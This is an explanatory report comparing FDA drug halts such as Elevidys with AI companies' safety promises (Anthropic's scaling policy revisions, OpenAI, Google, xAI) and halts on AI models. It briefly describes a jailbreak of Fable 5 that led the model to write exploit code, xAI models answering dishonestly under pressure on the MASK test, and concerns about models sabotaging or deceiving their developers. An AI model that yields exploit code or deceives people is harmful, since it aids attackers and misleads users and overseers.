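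By then the FDA was under pressure too. Families wrote to the agency and copied their representatives in Congress, according to News India Times' *What the ouster of a top FDA regulator shows*. Senator Ron Johnson took their concerns to the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and to President Trump. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board called the agency's action "a regulatory mugging" (quoted in Quartz's *Turmoil at the FDA means uncertainty for innovative new drugs*). Critics directed much of their anger at Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines and gene therapies and had long doubted that Elevidys worked. The activist Laura Loomer campaigned for his removal, citing his past criticism of Trump.

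On 28 July, after less than a week without shipments, the FDA said that patients who can walk could receive Elevidys again. It had concluded that the drug did not cause the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. But the boy's death was not one of the three the FDA had cited when it asked for the halt, and the agency did not address those three, as Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* pointed out. The FDA also said it would continue to listen to patients.

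This was a partial reversal under pressure. Clearing Elevidys of the Brazilian boy's death removed a possible fourth reason for the halt but did not change the original three. If officials had privately been worrying about the boy on 18 July, the reversal would have been partly a response to new evidence, but their announcement that day did not mention him. The reversal may still have been right, because all three of the original deaths were of people who could not walk, and Sarepta had already stopped supplying Elevidys to such patients. The wider halt therefore had a weak basis from the beginning.

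### What happened to Prasad and Elevidys

Prasad left the FDA the day after the reversal. The health department said he did not want to be a distraction and would spend more time with his family, but two people familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that he had been forced out, according to PBS NewsHour's *Controversial FDA vaccine chief departs agency after less than 3 months* (2025). Politico reported that Trump ordered his removal over the objections of Kennedy and Makary, who then worked to bring Prasad back. He returned on 9 August, eleven days after leaving, even though Loomer was lobbying against him (Cohrs Zhang, 2025, *Ousted vaccine regulator Vinay Prasad to return to FDA*).

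His removal was not a safety decision. The July halt did not resume when he returned, but the FDA did tighten the rules for Elevidys while he was there. In November 2025 it withdrew approval for patients who cannot walk, added its most prominent type of warning, and advised weekly liver tests for at least three months after treatment. It also required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year. Sarepta's June pause for the patients at greatest risk thus became part of the licence. Those patients may regain access, because Sarepta has been discussing with the FDA whether stronger immune-suppressing treatment could protect them.

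Prasad's second departure lasted. In March 2026 Makary announced that Prasad would leave at the end of April. Prasad had recently refused to let the FDA review a flu vaccine from Moderna, a decision the agency reversed within a week of it becoming public. The agency was also arguing openly with a small company over the company's treatment for Huntington's disease. CBS News' *Trump administration's embattled FDA vaccine chief is leaving again* describes both disputes. Makary resigned in May, and his acting successor has now resigned too (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

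Elevidys is still on sale, but the FDA's permission did not restore demand. By July 2026 its sales were declining and Sarepta had lost most of its market value over two years, Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

### Why medicines return with conditions

The FDA can revoke a medicine's licence, but the process can take months or even years. The agency therefore usually asks the company to stop selling the medicine, and companies almost always agree, according to WBUR. They have little choice, because they will still need the FDA's approval for their next label change, trial or product. Sarepta refused such a request at first, then agreed three days later.

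Stopping sales by agreement also makes it easier to start them again. A medicine that its maker has stopped selling can keep its approval, whereas one whose approval the FDA has formally withdrawn needs a new application and another review. The FDA can set conditions for resuming sales, and it can get much more from a company that wants to resume than from one whose product is selling normally. Allowing sales to resume is also less risky for the FDA because it can add restrictions or ask for another halt if more patients are harmed.

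Allowing a medicine back also produces information that a ban can't. After natalizumab returned, doctors reported hundreds more cases of PML, and researchers used them to work out who was most at risk. A blood test now helps doctors decide which patients should avoid the drug or stop taking it after a couple of years. Ariad's required study of ponatinib led to a new dosing plan in 2020, under which doctors cut the dose once the leukaemia responds. Some of this knowledge came from harm to patients, though, and small studies can miss rare harms. If a treatment killed one patient in a thousand, a study of 200 people would have less than a one-in-five chance of recording even one such death.

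Since 2007 American law has let the FDA require a safety programme, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), as a condition of selling a drug. The company writes the plan and, once the FDA approves it, runs it and reports on how well it works. The mildest programmes only send information to doctors. The strictest enrol every patient, require a test result before each supply, and allow only certified doctors and pharmacies to handle the drug. Before 2007 the FDA negotiated similar arrangements, including those for alosetron and natalizumab. In 1998 it used one to approve thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, four decades after the drug had caused severe birth defects around the world.

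It is unclear how well these programmes protect patients. In 2013 the health department's inspector general reviewed 49 of them and reported that the FDA had judged only seven to have met all their goals. The inspector general also found that the FDA had no reliable way to measure whether the programmes worked.

Regulators can later loosen the conditions. By 2016 doctors no longer had to enrol before prescribing alosetron. Clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells, had stricter rules for much longer. For about 35 years American pharmacies could not normally supply it without a recent blood test. The FDA ended that requirement in 2025, reasoning that the danger is greatest in the first months of treatment and that the paperwork was keeping patients from a drug they needed. It still advises doctors to order the tests, but pharmacists no longer have to check the results.

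## Which safety promises have AI companies weakened, and which have they kept?

An AI company can usually loosen a voluntary promise about its own models by posting a new document, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's consent to loosen the conditions on a dangerous medicine. Several of the largest AI developers have loosened promises this way. In other cases, a company kept the wording of a promise but read it narrowly, or never did what it had promised. A few promises have held, including two limits on military use that Anthropic refused to drop when the US government threatened its business.

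Much of the record is about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, partly because its changes are easy to find. It posts old versions of its main safety policy and keeps a changelog. A company that published less could weaken its promises just as often but appear to have kept more of them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

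Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then have to guard the model's weights more closely and make the model much harder to misuse.

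Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Williams and Freund found only a narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

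Anthropic widened that exception in October 2024. The new clause, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. This made the promise to pause a conditional commitment, binding only if others do the same, sixteen months before newspapers reported that Anthropic had abandoned it. Anthropic left the new clause off its list of the most notable changes in that version.

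| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Rivals' conduct could justify weaker safeguards; full testing every six months instead of three | Formal reports on capabilities and safeguards; a threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
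| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Little of substance | An oversight trust can demand outside review of risk reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff must see unredacted reports; a narrower threshold for automated research | Anthropic must disclose its redactions |

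Some of these changes are ordinary maintenance. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval because, it said, the three-month schedule had led to rushed tests, and it admitted missing one deadline by three days. The March 2025 change was more significant. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level-3 model. It dropped that promise about seven weeks before releasing its first model under level-3 protections, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels. It had described some higher thresholds by then, but Williams and Freund point out that it never clearly defined the level-4 safeguards. Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped the promise in the changelog at the back of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but its website summary of the same update mentions only the vaguer commitment that replaced it.

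Anthropic's May 2025 change came even closer to the release, on 14 May, eight days before that first model came out. It narrowed the threats that level-3 security had to protect against. Until then the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly skilled employees under a foreign government's control. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights.

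According to the changelog, Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft of the model's weights by one of the few employees able to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, gives a more practical reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that protecting the weights from such employees would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". Both reasons may be true. The first is that the danger was small, while the second suggests that the company changed the standard because it could not meet it by the release date. The change was therefore a partial reversal with mixed causes.

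### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

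The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until it can match them. Neither situation is likely to arise often, because it takes only one close competitor to rule out the first and one that can't make the argument to rule out the second.

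Anthropic kept the level-3 protections already in place but dropped its unilateral commitment to protect the weights of more advanced models from theft by governments. It also dropped a requirement that would have applied once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had judged that its newest model did not cross this threshold but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It removed the requirement just as it was becoming likely to apply, although it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model.

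Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models arrived before such studies finished. The second was that governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritizing competitiveness. The third was that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic cited the think tank RAND, which had called the strictest standards "currently not possible".

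Anthropic based these reasons on an argument about competition. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," in remarks reprinted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

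Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year and led the rewrite, said that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", or to declare that the safeguards were on track. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which "could be extremely damaging to the company". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he expected the problem to get worse. The company's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years.

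This is unusually frank evidence from someone who was there, though he was also defending his own work. It shows that the promise had influenced the company, since a promise that everyone expected to ignore would not have distorted anything. It also suggests that Anthropic could have asked someone else to decide whether its models had crossed the line, because the pressure arose from Anthropic making that decision when it would lose out from a pause. Version 3.0 did add some outside review, but it also removed the penalty.

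Anthropic reversed its promise to pause after two years and five months, and by the definitions used here it did so under pressure. In that time the company learned mainly that the danger was harder to measure and the remedies harder to build than it had expected, but it did not learn that the danger was smaller or easier to manage. It also named its competitors' behaviour as a central reason for the reversal. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so it only partly reversed the policy as a whole.

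### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". He reports that senior employees described the policy in ways that made a pause sound like a real possibility, and that the company benefited from this. He also rejects the defence that the policy had always been conditional. The 2024 clause applied when another developer reached a threshold first, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic may be the first to cross it.

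Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so. He helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and never thought that a voluntary pause by one company was a realistic aim. But he concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic was binding itself, "and Anthropic is responsible for that".

That concession settles much of the argument. Anthropic had used the word "commit" in bold type and advertised the pause as the policy's most notable feature. People could be entitled to rely on the promise even though Anthropic had the right to revise it later. The critics' case is weaker on what Anthropic should have done next. Mowshowitz himself says that hardly anyone wanted the company to keep its word if that meant a pause that made no sense, and he thinks announcing the change was better than waiting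 to break the promise on the day of a release.

Williams and Freund reached a similar view after first disliking the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they value the new risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. They still worry most that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, saw the change as a sign of wider trouble. He told TIME that Anthropic had moved into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

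Mowshowitz also recalls an earlier dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Many people believed it had, and when Anthropic later advanced the frontier, the company said it had never made that promise. Without a dated text nobody can settle the question, so the case cannot go into a count of safety decisions.

### The threshold in November 2026

On 10 November, less than nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI itself improves. It based this judgment on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on the models it already had (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The old policy would have required much stronger security at a similar threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's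 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar threshold, for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. It required at least enough security to protect the weights from theft by governments. Anthropic had also committed not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The current policy instead calls for ambitious security research, close monitoring of the company's own development work, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews.

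The old policy would not necessarily have forced a pause in November. Its thresholds applied to what a particular model could do, and Anthropic said that its newest released model probably did not meet them. Anthropic could also have used the 2024 exception if a rival was in the same position, but it would then have had to explain publicly why it was lowering its safeguards. Because of the rewrite, it did not have to give that explanation.

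The July 2026 revision had also made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic specified that AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing it if other factors kept overall progress steady or slowing. The company declared the threshold met anyway, which is some evidence that it did not rewrite the definition to avoid that result.

On 30 November Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), although its policy did not require it to. Version 3.1 of the policy had made explicit that Anthropic could pause releases whenever it saw fit. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost.

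### Promises at OpenAI, Google and xAI

The cases at other companies are easier to compare when sorted by what the company did with its promise.

| Promise | Made | What the company did | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | 2023 | Rewrote it in 2024 and 2026 | Reversal under pressure |
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | 2018 | Rewrote its principles without it in 2025 | Reversal under pressure |
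| OpenAI: safeguards that do not depend on rivals | 2023 | Rewrote them in 2025 | Partial reversal under pressure |
| OpenAI: protection against misbehaviour by models skilled at hacking | 2025 | Reinterpreted it in 2026 | Disputed |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for alignment | 2023 | Ignored it, by press accounts | Never carried out |
| xAI: a revised safety framework within three months | 2025 | Ignored the deadline | Carried out late |
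| xAI: dishonesty rate below 50% on one test | 2025 | Kept it that year, narrowly | No reversal in 2025 |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | By 2025 | Kept them in 2026 | Still in force |

Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted longest of those that companies later dropped. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it published new principles without those exclusions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, but did not argue that AI weapons had become less dangerous. The company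 still promised human oversight and respect for international law, which limit how it does such work but don't rule it out.

OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is somewhat stricter than a similar one Anthropic added six months earlier, which Anthropic could use when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. Adding such a clause is a partial reversal even if the company never uses it, because the safeguards now depend on what other developers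 do.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. The framework's text had not changed, and the dispute was about what it meant. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, which it did not think this one could do.

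OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff intended. But the company interpreted an ambiguous sentence in its own favour after it had a product ready, and it used indirect tests to support its claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Interpreting a promise narrowly can have the same effect as rewriting it, but gives outsiders no new version to compare with the old one. The disagreement also had legal consequences, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

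OpenAI reportedly failed to provide computing power it had promised for safety research. In July 2023 it announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received anything close to 20%.

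OpenAI did not publish figures showing whether it kept the promise, which was vague enough to be hard to check. The company did not say how much computing power it had secured, or how much of the 20% it would provide in the first year. The promise also did not restrict anything dangerous, so it is not a safety decision as defined here. But it shows that a count based on published texts can miss broken promises, because OpenAI could have failed to deliver without changing the text.

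xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would have a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August. One of its criteria was that a model should give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models will contradict what they appear to believe when someone pressures them to lie. Grok 4 scored 43%, and its successor Grok 4.1, released that November, scored up to 49%. xAI was within its limit both times, but the limit was so loose that the company could keep its promise while its models became less honest. Keeping a weak promise is poor evidence of restraint.

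### How outsiders count the changes

Nobody has a complete list of safety promises by AI companies, and the people who keep partial lists have their own views on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, which found in 2026 that four leading developers had retreated from commitments to pause. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and has since campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. For the 2025 editions of the index, the institute collected public documents and companies' answers to a survey, arranged them under more than 30 indicators, and asked a panel of outside experts to grade each company.

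The grades depend on the experts' judgment, and the institute chooses both the experts and the indicators. The finding about pauses depends less on the experts, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic's texts clearly support it. But we can't calculate a rate from a finding that four companies weakened their commitments, because it doesn't include how many commitments each company had made.

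The Midas Project runs a tracker that records and dates changes to AI companies' published policies, which can include edits the companies don't announce. The tracker can't show when a company quietly stops keeping a promise, and a long list of edits will include many trivial ones. The Midas Project also campaigns publicly against AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025 during the lawsuit with Musk. It was the accuser in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so it should not be treated as a neutral judge there. The tracker is still useful because readers can check its entries against the original pages.

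Academic researchers have come closest to counting kept promises as well as broken ones. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments that developers made to the White House from July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

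These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so the low figure is weak evidence that the weights were badly protected. Bommasani and Klyman have also long argued that AI companies should disclose more, and treating silence as failure suits that view. The rule is defensible for promises made to the public, since a promise that nobody can check gives the public little assurance. But the study assessed conduct at only one time, so it can't show how many promises companies kept at first and later abandoned.

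### Promises that held

Anthropic has kept its level-3 protections since May 2025, even though it was never certain that its models were dangerous enough to need them. Karnofsky credits the old policy with much of this. Blocking attempts to misuse a model took work from many departments with other priorities, and he thinks the company would not have achieved it without a public goal that its leaders supported. Anthropic has also met some of the public goals that replaced its stricter commitments. It had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished early, in October 2026. Anthropic set this goal and graded the result itself, so this is modest evidence that it keeps its promises.

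In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In November he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that this work had begun. It is too soon to know whether it will continue if an evaluator finds something that Anthropic would rather not publish.

The hardest test came from the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, but it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to use a Cold War law to compel it to cooperate. The supply-chain label is meant for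 suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

This happened in the same week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The documents give little support for connecting the two events, as Enterprise AI World's headline did. Karnofsky had been working on the new policy for about a year, and it concerned when Anthropic would train and release models, while the Pentagon's complaint was about what customers could do with them. Hegseth had not asked Anthropic to drop the promise, and Anthropic refused what he did ask for.

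The two promises also required different things of Anthropic. To keep the military limits, it had to go on refusing two specific uses of a product it already sold, which it could do while continuing to build better models. The promise to pause would have required it to stop competing at some future date, based on tests it did not trust. Mowshowitz harshly criticized the new policy but gave Anthropic credit for refusing the two military uses. He now has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that says it will do so later.

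Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the president's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. These first rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to keep working with other federal agencies.

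## How long do halts on AI models last?

Of the seven halts on AI models listed below that have ended, most lasted about a month or less, and the developer usually added safeguards before resuming. One of the seven, a US order of June 2026, lasted 18 days and is the clearest case of a government taking an AI product off the market. Several halts from the autumn of 2026 are still in force.

| Halt | Ordered by | Reason given | Dates | Length | What ended it, and what changed |
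|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version of GPT-2 | OpenAI | Fake news, spam, impersonation | 14 February to 5 November 2019 | Nearly 9 months | No strong evidence of misuse; little changed |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data-protection authority | Privacy, access by children | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | 4 weeks | OpenAI met conditions on privacy and age |
| Mythos for the general public | Anthropic | Skill at hacking | 7 April to 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks | A public version with strong filters |
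| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | A way around safeguards | 12 to 30 June 2026 | 18 days | A new filter and promises of early testing |
| Some training, including Astra's | OpenAI | An attack by its models; Astra's skill at hacking | Ended by mid-August 2026 | 2 weeks | Tighter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | OpenAI | The same | Ended 28 August 2026 | Over 2 weeks | Stricter security requirements |
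| Release of Astra | OpenAI | Skill at hacking | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | 27 days | Stronger protections against misuse |

### GPT-2, ChatGPT in Italy and Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, watching for misuse in between, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had also published their own copy of the model in August, so withholding the original no longer protected people much. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and had little to gain from releasing it, so the reversal was based on evidence. But that evidence was weak, because it came from the smaller versions, and people could have found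 worse uses for the full model.

Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, shortly after a bug had exposed some users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train its models, and that nothing kept young children off the service. OpenAI blocked Italian users. In April the authority published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored access on the 28th after adding a fuller privacy notice, a form for users to object to the use of their data, and a question about age. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, had called the ban disproportionate, but the authority kept its conditions and continued its investigation. It allowed the service back with restrictions, based on evidence that OpenAI had fixed some of the problems, though children could still lie about their age.

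Anthropic's Mythos model came out in stages too. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the company first shared it with a limited group in April 2026, warning that its ability to find security flaws made wider distribution too risky. By early June, about 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive work. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new version for Glasswing partners, but its filters pass many cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model.

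Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want a popular new product, but there is no record of anyone demanding the release. The public launch was therefore a restricted reinstatement based on evidence. Anthropic kept its restriction on the version with fewer safeguards.

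### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, with immediate effect, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the requirement as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

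The letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find weaknesses in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had found that other public models could discover the same flaws without a jailbreak. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older and smaller models.

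Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen Amazon's findings, also described the prompts as supporting defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Programmers need to find flaws to fix them, and Moussouris argued that any fix to the model would make it less useful to defenders.

The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on two powers. The first lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the department applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The department also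 treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument the department could have made. A foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might give away some of the technology. But under export rules, giving a program's machine-readable code to a foreign national in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

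Security experts had organised more quickly. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, arranged *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. More than 100 people had signed it by Monday, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026), and nearly 150 had by Tuesday. The signatories agreed that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but wrote that the models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". They argued that taking the best tools from defenders would therefore help attackers, who could use other models. They asked the government to lift the order, regulate through scientific tests and public rules, and give companies time to fix problems. Many signatories used such tools in their work, which gave them an interest in the outcome but also made them well placed to judge the flaw.

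### How the models came back

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, while Dario Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards but far more users. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

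Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, to tell them about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

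*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a return to the earlier status quo. That is nearly true for customers, but Anthropic had taken on new obligations to the government, so the case is a restricted reinstatement.

### Was it a safety decision, and what ended it?

The order counts as a safety decision because it was dated, restricted a product and had the stated purpose of keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile users. But there are reasons to doubt that this was the motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and officials used the term "radical Democrat" for a security researcher who had helped the company assess Amazon's findings. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the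 order. He would not confirm press reports that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

Still, the case lacks the clearest signs of a pretext. Amazon's report came before the order, so officials did not have to search for a reason afterwards, and they had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. They more likely acted on a real report that they understood poorly.

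Why the order ended is less clear. The new filter did protect against the technique that had worried officials. But according to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the filter can't have reduced the danger much. Most of the evidence that the flaw was minor was also available within three days of the order.

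The people demanding a reversal had limited power over the Commerce Department. It could ignore an open letter, and a lawsuit would take time. Anthropic was under more pressure than the government, because it had lost its best products while preparing to sell shares and knew that officials could take them away again. The government got new commitments from Anthropic in return for lifting an order that may not have been lawful. Both pressure and evidence contributed to the reversal, but evidence probably contributed more.

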